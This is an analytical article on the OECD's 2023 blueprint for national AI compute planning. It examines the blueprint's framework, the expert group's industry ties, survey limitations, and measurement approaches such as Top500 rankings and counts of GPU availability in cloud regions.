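# The OECD's 2023 blueprint for national AI compute capacity

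## What the paper is and why it was written

On 28 February 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which 38 mostly wealthy countries compare and coordinate their policies, published *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, a planning guide for governments. "Compute" here means the chips, machines and software on which artificial intelligence (AI) runs. The OECD advises governments with an AI strategy to find out how much compute their country has and how much the strategy will need, then write a plan covering capacity, effectiveness and resilience.

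The blueprint does not commit any government to follow it. The OECD's Council, made up of the member countries' ambassadors, can adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which the OECD describes as a political commitment without legal force. The blueprint is neither of these. The OECD published it as number 350 of its Digital Economy Papers, a series of policy reports that an OECD committee has officially declassified, along with occasional working papers meant to share early knowledge. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy, whose members are government delegates, approved and declassified the blueprint on 23 December 2022, yet the OECD's catalogue lists it as a working paper.

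### Training, inference and the chips behind them

Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which engineers have a computer find patterns in data instead of writing out the rules themselves. The result is a model, usually a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers called weights together with a recipe for combining them with an input. Training is the process of finding good values for the weights. Inference is each later use of the model, when the computer combines the weights with an input, such as an image or a question, to produce an output. A single web search or request to a voice assistant can involve inference.

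One training run takes far more computing than one inference. During training, the computer processes each piece of data many times, adjusting the weights a little each time. It also needs memory to keep the training data accessible throughout. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the calculation only runs forward. Developers therefore tend to train on large central machines, whereas a phone can run some kinds of inference by itself.

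Over an AI system's whole life, using it (inference) often takes more compute than training it, because developers train a system a few times and people then use it over and over. Suppose one training run takes as much calculation as ten million uses. Three runs then equal thirty million uses, a total that a popular service can pass within days. The OECD holds that inference typically needs more compute in total, and the spending figures it could obtain only weakly support this. A large cloud company, which would not let the OECD name it, estimated that its business customers spent 3 to 4.5% of their computing budgets on training AI and 4 to 4.5% on inference. The split matters to planners because a country whose firms mostly use or adapt other people's models needs different machines from one that means to train the largest models itself.

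An ordinary central processing unit (CPU) handles a wide range of tasks. Neural networks need enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, much of which can be done at the same time, and engineers design accelerators for this work. The best known are the graphics processing unit (GPU) and the tensor processing unit (TPU). Their speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part.

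The OECD gives the growth of training needs in FLOPS, which measures a computer's speed, but the size of a training run is the total number of operations, or speed multiplied by time. A machine that sustains one petaFLOPS, or a million billion operations a second, performs about 86 billion billion operations in a day. The mistake does not affect the trend the OECD describes, which is based partly on a 2018 calculation by the AI company OpenAI. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of chip improvement, would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period.

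### From a 2019 principle to a task force

The blueprint's formal basis is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its Principle 2.2, headed "Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI", commits governments to develop and open up an ecosystem that includes "digital technologies and infrastructure". The principle did not mention computing power until the OECD revised it in 2024 to name "computational" infrastructure. Another clause of the 2019 text instructed the digital policy committee to develop a measurement framework for AI policy.

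OECD staff cited both passages in October 2020, when they proposed a group on AI compute in the concept note *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020). (ONE AI is the OECD's network of outside AI experts.) They argued that policy makers had considered data and algorithms but overlooked the computing infrastructure behind them. They planned to invite academics, consultants, chipmakers, cloud companies, data-centre operators and public bodies that run computing infrastructure. Keith Strier, vice president for worldwide AI initiatives at NVIDIA, the leading seller of accelerators, had already come forward as a candidate for co-chair.

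In January 2021, while the OECD was still assembling the task force, Strier told the technology news site VentureBeat that a prime minister or president would want to know how much AI infrastructure the country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough. He repeated these questions in the group's overview note, *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, and in *Computing to win*, an Atlantic Council article he wrote with the economist Saurabh Mishra. In the 2023 blueprint, they are the "three fundamental questions" of a national plan. The group first met in April 2021, so the questions came before its research.

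Karine Perset, who ran the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, told VentureBeat that some member countries were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI who was joining the task force, compared compute to oil and electricity, which governments could hardly make policy about if nobody measured them. The comparison is a good argument for measuring compute, but it also shows the difficulty, because compute has no single unit like the barrel or the kilowatt-hour. In 2021 Perset hoped for a single metric that economists could set beside income or inequality. By 2023 the OECD conceded that an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute" had not proved possible.

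In 2021, Strier planned a framework for measuring a country's compute, a tool for comparing countries and a model for judging whether a country had enough. The blueprint contains a preliminary version of the framework, made up of questions and candidate indicators, but no comparison tool of its own and no model for judging whether a country has enough compute.

### The people and the method

The task force became the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate (now listed on the OECD's *AI Compute* page as the Expert Group on AI Compute). Its co-chairs at publication were Strier; Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Tamsin Heath, deputy director for economic security at the United Kingdom's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Two other British officials, Jennifer Tyldesley and Sana Khareghani, had been co-chairs earlier, as had Satoshi Matsuoka, director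 of Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science. Celine Caira of the OECD led the drafting. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, contributed to it, and Perset gave input.

The group's member list of February 2023 has 61 names. Twenty-five were from the delegations of 14 countries, 16 from business, and 12 from civil society and academia; the rest were OECD staff and one consultant. NVIDIA, Intel, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had people in the group. No African government had a delegate, and neither did China or India, although the group was concerned with gaps between advanced and emerging economies.

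A group like this knows things that few ministries know. But it also includes firms that stand to gain if governments conclude that they need more compute, and the man who framed its questions worked for one of them. The group's agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a shortage than an independent count would be, though this doesn't show that commercial interests influenced the text. The OECD has some safeguards. Its staff wrote the blueprint, and a committee of government delegates approved it. Under the terms of reference that the OECD (2024) later issued for all its AI expert groups, members receive no pay from the OECD, must avoid conflicts of interest and cannot issue official guidance in its name.

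To define and scope AI compute, the Expert Group held eight meetings between April 2021 and April 2022, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey that drew 118 respondents. The paper also draws on public data and academic papers, but nobody measured any country's compute for it. The result is organised expert judgement, and the OECD is fairly open about that, describing the planning considerations as "the outcome of extensive discussions" among members.

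### The gap the OECD wanted to close

According to the OECD, many countries had written AI strategies without fully assessing whether they had the compute to carry them out. The most concrete support for this at the time came from Mishra and Strier, who reviewed 40 national AI plans for the Atlantic Council. The plans averaged 23,202 words, of which 269, or about 1.2%, dealt with compute. France, Norway, India and Singapore were among the exceptions, with longer sections on it. The count is good evidence that the strategies contained little about compute, but weaker evidence that governments had no plans, because a government can set out its computing investments elsewhere. Korea published a ten-year strategy for high-performance computing in May 2021, and European countries have pooled supercomputer spending since 2018 in a joint body, EuroHPC. The OECD lists both, but says such programmes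 serve science in general and seldom start from an estimate of what AI will need. That criticism is narrower than saying governments neglected compute, and easier to defend.

The OECD has since softened this claim slightly. The abstract published with the blueprint said that no country "has data on, or a targeted plan for" its AI compute capacity. The text of 12 June 2023, which replaced a version of 17 April, has "sufficient data" instead, though the OECD's web pages still carry both wordings. The first claim was too strong by the blueprint's own account, since Canada had launched an assessment of its researchers' computing needs in 2020 and the United Kingdom began its own review in 2022. The French abstract in the June document is milder still, saying only that countries often fail to establish whether they have enough capacity. The English text still says that no country has a targeted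 plan.

The paper has a reasonable claim to be new. Clifford Lynch, director of the Coalition for Networked Information, told his organisation's mailing list that it was the first thinking he had seen on national planning for AI compute as distinct from research supercomputing. Mishra and Strier had already urged governments to write such plans, with sections on capacity, effectiveness and resilience, but they did so in a short article.

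The OECD's second concern, after the missing data, is the compute divide, a gap in access to AI compute. Within countries, it tends to separate companies from universities. The OECD had evidence of this from researchers who traced the compute behind landmark AI systems and found that industry was increasingly training the large ones. Between countries, the divide separates advanced from emerging economies. The early argument for this was mostly an analogy. Strier told VentureBeat that the gap then opening between elite and lesser universities would also open between nations. The OECD writes more carefully that divides "can emerge or deepen". It expects those with less access to lose productivity and competitiveness, but it doesn't estimate how much growth a country loses by lacking compute.

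### What counts as AI compute, and what the paper leaves out

The Expert Group found no standard definition of AI compute, so it defined the term as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support specialised AI workloads efficiently. A workload is a job given to a computer, such as training a model. A stack is a set of layers that work together: processors, memory, storage, the network that links them, and the software that runs on top. The definition refers to stacks because a warehouse of accelerators is not much use without fast connections or suitable software. The amount needed can range from a laptop to a cluster of thousands of chips, and the stack may sit in a data centre, in the cloud (where users rent it over the internet) or "at the edge", in devices such as phones.

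The definition uses efficiency to separate AI compute from general-purpose computing, because ordinary computers can also run AI, only more slowly and with more energy. But the group set no threshold for efficiency, and many supercomputers run both AI and other work, such as climate models, so two statisticians could accept the definition and still count different machines. The group called it a working definition that it might refine. The OECD also used it in a companion report, *Measuring the environmental impacts of artificial intelligence compute and applications*. *The geography of AI compute*, a later OECD work, described AI compute more simply as the specialised hardware and software needed to train and run AI models.

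National AI compute capacity means all the resources that can support the development and use of AI towards a country's policy goals, not only the machines that its government owns.

The blueprint deals mainly with machine learning and leaves out symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand. This omission matters little, because symbolic systems have no training stage and need much less computing. The blueprint also leaves out the compute used to collect, clean and prepare data before training, so a government that budgets only for training and inference will somewhat underestimate the compute it needs.

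A more serious obstacle is that the handful of companies that dominate AI hardware and cloud services often treat figures on national supply or customer demand as confidential. VentureBeat reported in 2021 that the task force would exclude the big public clouds, military systems and edge devices from its count. By 2023 the OECD had added cloud and edge computing to its framework, but it still could not make the companies disclose what they had installed in each country.

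## The framework for a national compute plan

Without the companies' figures, the Expert Group could not tell any country how much AI compute it had or needed, so it gave governments questions to work through. The OECD's advice can be arranged as four steps. A government first works out how much computing the goals in its national AI strategy would take. It then draws up a profile of the country. Next, it chooses between a few large systems and many small ones. Finally, it examines its compute under the headings of capacity, effectiveness and resilience, and writes the plan.

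This order is a reconstruction. The OECD numbers only its three fundamental questions, two sample country profiles and three stages for measuring capacity. It also discusses large and small systems before the profile, though a government can hardly choose between them without knowing what skills, networks and electricity it has.

### From strategy to machines

The first step is difficult because governments write AI strategies in terms of goals, such as better health care, whereas engineers size computers by workload. The OECD recommends reviewing existing capacity and the needs of public and private users, but it has no method for converting a goal into a quantity of compute.

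The Expert Group suggests seven factors for the profile: economic development, the telecommunications network, the AI strategy and private-sector needs, digital adoption, the supply of usable data, the workforce's knowledge of AI, and geography, including access to supply chains and room for data centres. Its sample "emerging economy" has a mature network but few data centres and a low level of scientific and technical education. Officials there might look for ways to use the global supply of compute, form partnerships that build infrastructure and train people, and plan for a baseline of capacity. The sample "advanced economy" has plenty of data centres and skilled people. Its officials might check whether local businesses can access the existing compute, and plan to "double down on existing investments". The second suggestion assumes that the country needs more compute, though whether it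 does is one of the blueprint's main questions.

Scaling up means buying a small number of large systems to train the most complex models, for example in language processing or precision medicine. Scaling out means buying many smaller ones for teaching, workforce training and ordinary research. The OECD gives Thailand and Indonesia as examples of scaling out, where universities have installed small AI clusters with government support. It links scaling up to breakthroughs in chosen fields, and scaling out to spreading AI across the economy.

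The goal does not determine the size of machine as closely as this suggests. A bank or farming cooperative that wants to use AI mostly needs inference, which it can rent from a very large data centre. One shared machine can also widen access. In June 2026 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations opened a USD 16 million computing facility in Indonesia for startups, universities and public agencies that cannot afford their own, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *The Architecture of Inclusion*. Small machines are a poorer substitute for a large one because a single job cannot run across several of them, as the OECD points out in its discussion of supercomputer rankings.

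Even so, the case for small systems has some independent support. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on interviews with more than 20 policy makers and experts in Canada, the European Union, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. It reported that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters of GPUs for development work. This is also expert testimony, so it isn't a stronger type of evidence than the Expert Group's, but most of it comes from other people.

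### Capacity

The three stages are to measure current supply and demand, estimate future supply and demand, and keep monitoring both. On supply, the most useful question is whether all the compute in a country is available for use. If a machine sits idle because it has too few technicians, or because only weather scientists may use it, the plan should fix that before paying for another. A government also has to decide how much of its general-purpose computing can serve AI, and whether to count servers abroad that its firms use through the cloud. Outside data will not provide the total, since the OECD's later mapping of AI compute records which types of chip are available in each place but not how many.

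The Expert Group's questions about demand cover who needs AI compute and how needs differ by sector, application and stage in a system's life. The stage can change a plan a good deal, because training takes a lot of computing in a short period, which may favour renting, while a service in constant use may justify owning machines. Need also depends on price, so a university department will report a much larger need if the compute is free. The OECD asks how cost affects demand but doesn't say what price a government should assume when measuring it.

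The Expert Group lists 13 bullet points of questions on current supply and demand but only two on future demand, one on emerging sectors or applications of national importance and one on different types of AI. The OECD admits that forecasting is difficult. Davies and Vipra found that governments that had already bought AI systems also had no reliable forecasts, so they based their spending decisions on judgement. They warn that governments would have bought too much compute if leading models came to need far less of it.

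Monitoring is partly meant to prevent such mistakes. The Expert Group wants governments to ask what share of their systems could become obsolete and what share they could upgrade cheaply. The builders of the British supercomputer ARCHER2, for example, used only CPUs. According to Davies and Vipra, some people now think that was the wrong choice because the design is poorly suited to AI research. A government that takes this risk seriously would buy in phases or choose modular equipment.

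### Effectiveness

Effectiveness concerns whether people can make good use of the machines. The OECD divides it into people, policy, innovation and access.

The "people" part of the framework mainly concerns whether a country has enough workers who can configure the hardware and software and keep them running. The OECD warns that skilled labour may be the bottleneck. If so, a government would gain more by spending on salaries and training than by buying more chips.

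The policy questions include whether existing laws suit AI, whether governments have considered partnerships with foreign cloud providers, and whether they might subsidise powerful laptops for developers, researchers and students. The OECD argues that a data-science laptop or workstation, which needs no data centre, can broaden access to AI.

Innovation is the weakest of the four parts. For example, the Expert Group asks which advances in computing affected the domestic AI ecosystem over the past decade, but it's hard to see how the answer would change what a government does. A better question is whether new technology has made national training programmes outdated.

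Access covers cost and usage rights, meaning the rules on who may use a machine and for what. If a national laboratory admits only academics, start-ups can't use its computer, and changing the rule costs less than buying a second computer. But being eligible may not be enough. Davies and Vipra describe a gap between the users governments intend to reach and those they do reach, and a risk that the benefits go to researchers and firms already familiar with public compute.

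The OECD advises countries to provide access to compute through a mix of state-owned or state-sponsored supercomputers, partnerships with cloud providers, small university clusters and individual workstations. Mishra and Strier had made a similar case in their Atlantic Council article, which described public cloud services as a complement to domestic investment. Renting gives users access quickly and leaves some of the risk with the provider. The blueprint covers the drawbacks of renting only briefly. Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers for commercial cloud services may simply subsidise the dominant companies, and that they do not reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

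### Resilience

The questions on resilience deal with security and sovereignty, which the OECD breaks down into location, ownership and supply chains, and with environmental sustainability.

The OECD says compute "could be considered" sovereign if it is subject to domestic laws. This is a low bar, because a foreign company can own a data centre in the country, fill it with foreign chips and still fall under national law. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites research showing that a test based on data location or policy can overstate a country's real control, which also depends on ownership and supply chains. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. The Expert Group does ask about ownership and supply chains separately,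 so a careful government could place itself on such a range. It would then have to decide how much control each use needs, since a state-owned machine might be justified for military communications but not for a tourism chatbot.

On supply chains, the Expert Group asks whether a country could find other sources after a global shock. Most countries probably could not, at least for the best chips, since the World Bank finds that one or a few firms monopolise compute at key points in the chain. A plan can still provide for spare parts, longer use of old machines or contracts with more than one cloud provider. Mishra and Strier made a more definite proposal in their Atlantic Council article. They wanted each country to have a continuity plan for critical public research and government functions, and possibly a strategic reserve of compute. The blueprint calls for contingency planning but does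 not propose a reserve.

Sustainability covers energy, water, carbon emissions, electronic waste and mining. The OECD leaves most of the detail to its 2022 companion report on AI's environmental footprint, prepared with experts from the Global Partnership on AI. That report covers the energy and minerals used to make hardware and the energy and water used by data centres. The sustainability question in the blueprint most likely to change a plan is whether the electricity grid can support the compute the country wants. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) likewise argues that regions short of grid capacity, water or connectivity face real barriers to running AI, whatever their software skills. A country that moves compute within its borders to gain control over it also takes on the demand for power and water.

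The OECD discusses efficiency under sustainability, but efficiency matters just as much for capacity. It cites work by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the start-up MosaicML, whose chief scientist advised the Expert Group, on training neural networks up to seven times faster. If a country's researchers could achieve a similar gain through better software, an estimate of the hardware they need could be several times too high.

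### The six findings

The OECD closes with six preliminary findings, which read more like recommendations:

- Governments should take AI compute into account in their AI policies.
- They should collect more national and regional data, using common terms and measures.
- Policy makers need to know more about what AI systems demand, especially at the inference stage, because most existing data covers training.
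- Statisticians should separate AI compute from general-purpose compute.
- Workers need access to the relevant skills and training.
- Analysts should map the supply chains so that governments can prepare for shortages.

Four of these are requests for better information, and none calls for governments to buy more machines. The OECD goes no further than saying that domestically owned compute may deserve attention, depending on a country's needs and security priorities. This restraint is sensible because so little had been measured.

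### An invented country

Suppose a country called Orsania (invented, as are its figures) fits the "emerging economy" profile. It has good mobile networks, two small data centres and few engineers. In its AI strategy, the government promises crop advice by phone in local languages, computer analysis of chest X-rays in district hospitals, and 2,000 graduates with AI training. The ministry has $60 million, and a supplier has offered to build a national supercomputer for that sum.

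The framework helps the ministry assess the offer of a supercomputer. None of Orsania's three goals involves training a large model from scratch. The country can adapt and run existing models, and students can learn on small machines, so it should add more small machines rather than one large one. The ministry counts current supply and finds 60 accelerators in the universities, busy only a quarter of the time. From the framework's questions on people and access, it learns that they are underused because there is one technician and the rules exclude hospitals and companies. The grid near the capital also couldn't power the supercomputer. The ministry therefore turns down the offer, hires technicians, changes the rules, and plans for small clusters, some workstations and a cloud contract.

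The ministry then has to divide the money between buying accelerators and renting them abroad, and the framework doesn't explain how. Suppose an accelerator costs $30,000 to buy and $6,000 a year to house, power and staff. Over four years the total is $54,000, which would pay for 18,000 hours of rental abroad at $3 an hour. Four years contain about 35,000 hours, so buying is cheaper only if the ministry can keep the chip busy more than half the time. The Expert Group lists utilisation and rental prices as possible indicators but does not combine them into a rule like this.

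The hospitals' case is harder to decide because the health ministry wants patients' scans to stay under Orsanian law, and nobody in the country rents out accelerators. If the hospitals bought their own chips and used them only a fifth of the time, each hour of use would cost about $7.70, compared with $3 for renting abroad. The OECD tells governments to consider the trade-off between domestic and foreign compute, but gives them no way to judge whether legal control is worth paying more than twice as much. Comparing Orsania with other countries would not help much either, since a neighbour with three times as many accelerators may be wasting them.

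### What expert discussion can support

Discussion among practitioners is good evidence for what belongs on a checklist. People who have run large computers know things that an official buying a first cluster may not, such as that technicians are scarce and that a badly chosen design ages quickly. Their discussions are much weaker evidence for quantities and priorities. The Expert Group lists 59 bullet points under the three dimensions with no weights, thresholds, costs or order of importance. The OECD says the considerations are not exhaustive and vary with national circumstances, but a small ministry can't research 59 points at once. Advice on which five to start with would have been more useful to it than the last twenty points.

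The list also seems to have been built up piece by piece. A question about how cost affects supply appears word for word under both capacity and access, and fragile supply chains come up under both capacity and resilience. The three dimensions were already in Mishra and Strier's Atlantic Council article, so they did not come from the group's long deliberations. The OECD does not report any trial of the framework in a country. It also does not report any point on which members disagreed, so readers cannot tell which considerations nearly everyone thought essential and which were included because one member asked.

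The Expert Group included officials, academics, and chip and cloud companies, and the companies had rival interests in what governments bought. Together, the companies sold accelerators, supercomputers, cloud services and workstations, which were nearly all the options the OECD listed. The clearest sign of a seller's viewpoint, if it is one, is that the Expert Group asks whether governments have considered partnerships with foreign cloud providers, but does not ask what leaving a provider would cost or how a government might bargain with so few suppliers.

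Davies and Vipra advise governments in general to insulate their compute strategies from industry lobbying, for example through independent advisory bodies that include academics, civil society and smaller firms. They accept that officials still need industry's technical knowledge. Limiting industry influence is harder for a project like the OECD's, because the same companies hold the missing data. A government could ask them for the figures but let people with no commercial interest decide how much compute to buy.

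The checklist has the least detail on how governments should oversee powerful compute. The Expert Group asks whether laws create "red tape and other undue administrative burdens", and the OECD mentions protection against cyberattacks. Neither asks what a government should know about the largest training runs on its territory, or what safety conditions it should attach to publicly funded machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treated compute as a tool of oversight that governments can use to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. It also discussed the risks of these powers and the limits they need.

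The omission is understandable in a paper about economic goals, but it has practical consequences. A ministry that builds a public cluster has to write terms of use, which Davies and Vipra suggest could include open publication and safety testing. The ministry may also want machines for its own checks on AI systems, since a government with substantial public compute can support independent testing directly, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes. An official who followed the blueprint's questions on capacity could easily leave these checks out of the estimate of demand.

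## How national compute has been measured

The blueprint's first question is how much AI compute a country has. To answer it, officials must decide what to count, because much of the hardware that runs AI also does other work. According to the OECD, Google reported that machine learning took less than 15% of its energy use in 2019–21, so classing all of Google's data centres as AI compute would overstate the company's AI compute several times over. Counting only accelerators would understate a country's AI compute, since some AI runs on other hardware. An unnamed cloud company whose spending figures the OECD obtained estimated that about 40% of its business customers' AI spending went on platforms built around ordinary CPUs.

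A second problem is deciding which machines count as domestic. A firm may rent a machine through the cloud without its government knowing where the machine is, and some machines serve several countries. The supercomputer LUMI is in Finland but belongs to EuroHPC, the joint European programme. "Domestic" can refer to a machine's location, its owner or the law that governs it. Ireland and the United States could therefore both count an American company's data centre near Dublin, one by location and the other by ownership. The OECD leaves the definition to each country, which is reasonable for a national plan but makes it harder to answer the blueprint's third question, how a country compares with others.

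An annex to the blueprint lists possible indicators in eight groups. They include the number of students taking relevant degrees, the number of times a national AI plan mentions compute initiatives, and a machine's score on the MLCommons tests, which measure how fast it trains and runs AI models. Counting mentions in a plan would measure what governments write and reveal little about their machines. The OECD acknowledges that national totals may not exist for many of the indicators.

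Another annex lists 13 existing sources, several of which have no data specific to AI. Two of them, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index and Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, use the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in their infrastructure scores, so any fault in that ranking carries over into those scores.

### A survey of 118 people

In March and April 2022, the Expert Group surveyed people who knew something about AI compute. The blueprint's main text reports 118 "complete responses", but its annex describes the same 118 people as having "partially or fully completed" the survey. The annex must be right, because only 77 to 108 of them answered each of the most important questions.

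Of the 78 people who answered a question about measurement, 27% said their organisation had tools for measuring its AI compute, 22% said it used some metrics irregularly, 31% said it had none, and 20% did not know. Of 77 people, 52% said their organisation had trouble getting enough compute. Asked about the top barriers, 44% of 108 people named cost, 20% named expertise and 13% named availability.

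The survey had only 77 respondents. About 21 of them (27%) measured their compute, and 40 (52%) had trouble getting enough. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and this sample was not random. The Expert Group aimed the survey at people with relevant knowledge, and those who were short of compute had more reason to reply. Almost two-thirds of respondents worked for organisations with more than 250 people.

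The survey can't show which countries lack compute. More than half of the respondents were in the United States, Canada or the European Union, about six were in Asia, and two or three were in Africa. A bank's response counted the same as a small laboratory's, and none of the published questions covered how much more compute respondents needed. The survey also doesn't show that 44% of organisations short of compute blame the price. Only 40 people had said that they had trouble getting compute, so at least 68 of the 108 who answered the question about barriers had not.

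Even among people chosen for their knowledge, half worked for organisations that had no metrics for AI compute or did not know whether they had any. A government that asks its universities and companies how much AI compute they have should expect many not to know.

### Ranking supercomputers

The Top500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It orders them by Rmax, the highest speed each one achieved on Linpack, a test that involves solving a large set of linear equations. The OECD used the November 2022 list as a rough proxy for national capacity. China had 162 of the 500 systems (32%) and the United States had 127 (25%), though TOP500's *ORNL's Exaflop Machine Frontier Keeps Top Spot* (2022) put the American number at 126. When the OECD added up Rmax instead, the United States led with 44% of the total, followed by Japan with 13% and China with 11%.

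The 127 American systems supplied 44% of the list's total speed and the 162 Chinese systems 11%, so the average American machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one. Much of this difference came from Frontier, a computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Frontier achieved 1.102 exaFLOPS, where one exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. That was about half of the American share of the 4.86 exaFLOPS that HPCwire (2022), a trade publication, reported for all 500 systems. Without Frontier, the average American machine would have been only about two and a half times as fast as the average Chinese one.

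Neither the number of systems nor their total speed measures AI capacity. The number depends partly on how owners list their machines. Of the 41 new systems on the November 2022 Top500 list, 27 came from Lenovo, and according to HPCwire most of these were cloud systems that had been "creatively carved up" to gain more listings. Ten small machines can have the same total speed as one large machine, but they cannot replace it.

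Both figures also depend on owners choosing to take part. China kept at least two exascale machines, each capable of about one exaFLOPS, off the list. If each had achieved one exaFLOPS on Linpack, China's total would have risen from about 0.5 to 2.5 exaFLOPS, putting it ahead of the United States, which had 2.1. Some American machines are missing as well. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* lists the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among the centres that do not submit results.

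A more basic objection is that Linpack requires high-precision arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need, whereas AI can use less precise numbers that accelerators process much faster. In June 2026 the Chinese machine LineShine, which has only CPUs, took first place on Linpack with 2.198 exaFLOPS. On a second test that allows lower precision, it came fourth with 7.92 exaFLOPS, less than half the 16.7 achieved by the American machine El Capitan, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Experts told Reuters that the result may reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026). LineShine is an extreme case, but 223 of the 500 systems had no accelerators, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

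The 2026 list also gives reason to doubt the OECD's 2022 count. China had 30 systems on it, down from 162 in 2022, while the United States had 162, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Some older Chinese machines would have dropped out as the minimum speed rose from 1.73 to 2.66 petaFLOPS. But China's count fell by more than 80% while the country built LineShine, the world's fastest listed computer, so the fall probably has more to do with what Chinese owners submit than with what they have. LineShine alone supplied about 12% of the 2026 list's total speed, slightly more than all 162 Chinese systems did in 2022.

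TOP500 (2026) announced in November that the next list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, although Deloitte, a consultancy, had predicted that governments and companies would commit more than USD 100 billion to sovereign AI compute that year. The list is therefore a poor guide to where AI compute is growing.

### Counting cloud regions

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, a study by the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, instead looked at what cloud companies offer for rent. Cloud companies group connected data centres in one area into a region, and customers must choose the region in which a job will run. In October 2023 the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and recorded whether customers could rent any of five NVIDIA GPU models in each region. They found 187 regions in 39 countries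 or territories, of which 101 regions in 30 countries or territories had GPUs.

The researchers sorted countries by their best chip. The 17 countries in the "Compute North", including the United States and China, had the A100 (launched in 2020) or the H100 (2023), both suited to training advanced models. The 13 countries in the "Compute South" had only the V100 (2017), which is more useful for running models than for training them. All other countries were in the "Compute Desert", with no AI chips in these providers' public clouds.

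The OECD also reports this exercise, which it calls its 2023 pilot study. The study found that 13 OECD countries had public cloud compute fit for training and four had compute fit only for deployment, which leaves 21 of the 38 members with none. The country table in the Oxford paper yields the same figures, so the two publications are a single piece of evidence.

The method has three advantages over the Top500: it covers hardware that companies and researchers rent for AI, it does not depend on owners entering a competition, and others can check it easily. But a country's category can depend on a single region. Israel's only region offered the A100, which put the country in the Compute North. Switzerland had three regions, but only one had GPUs, and those were V100s, which put it in the Compute South.

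The labels are also easy to misread as measures of access. A Swiss company could train its model in an American cloud region, usually with little loss of speed. The researchers mainly wanted to know which governments could regulate AI through the machines on their territory, so location mattered a great deal. Location matters less to a government that only wants its firms to have enough compute.

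The main weakness of counting cloud regions is that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many chips each region has. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers, and none was willing or able to give numbers. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of a given type than regions elsewhere. If so, counting chips would show a wider gap than counting regions, but the researchers could not test the experts' view.

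The study also left out Google's own TPUs, private clusters and government machines. These omissions can make a large difference, as in Finland, which fell into the Compute Desert because its one cloud region had no GPUs. Finland was home to LUMI, then the third-fastest machine on the Top500, with 11,912 GPUs made by AMD. An official who relied on the cloud study would think Finland had no AI compute, although the Top500 would suggest it was among the best-supplied countries in the world.

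### From regions to zones

In October 2025 the OECD published a fuller version of the method, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Celine Caira, who led the drafting of the blueprint, was a co-author. The OECD presented the paper as a way to put the blueprint's data collection framework into practice. It covers nine providers that together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* lists them as the original six plus three European companies, OVH, Hetzner and Exoscale.

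The data now on the OECD's AI website come from a newer, automated version. The OECD queries the providers' public interfaces and records which chips they offer in each availability zone, a smaller unit within a cloud region that may contain one or more data centres. It then puts each type of chip into one of four tiers:

- Tier 1 chips can train models, adapt existing ones (fine-tuning) and run them.
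- Tier 2 chips can do fine-tuning and inference.
- Tier 3 chips can do only inference.
- Tier 4 chips are not capable of AI work.

Each zone gets the tier of its best chip, and zones without any GPU form a separate group. This makes the data simple to read but hides very large differences. A zone with a single A100 and a zone with thousands of B300s, a much newer NVIDIA chip, would both be Tier 1. Tier 1 also includes the RTX 6000 Ada, a card NVIDIA sells for desktop workstations. The tier boundaries are also not fully consistent, since the list puts Google's TPU v3 in both Tier 1 and Tier 2.

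The problem gets worse when the OECD calculates the share of a country's zones in each tier. A country whose only zone has one A100 scores 100% for Tier 1. A country with ten zones, six with thousands of B300s each and four with no GPUs, scores 60%, although it has thousands of times as much compute. The OECD acknowledges this limit and hopes to add estimates of energy use and data-centre capacity. Until then, the percentages are safer for tracking where a type of chip is available than for ranking countries.

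Comparisons over time are also difficult, because a country could appear to gain or lose compute when only the method had changed. The pilot counted regions, while the current data count zones. The providers have changed too. The current data cover Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Huawei was in the pilot but is not in the current data. The OECD plans to add it later, along with Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips.

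### Location, owner and chipmaker

A data centre's location alone does not settle who controls it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides the question into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators. An Amazon data centre in Ireland with NVIDIA chips is Irish on the first level and American on the other two.

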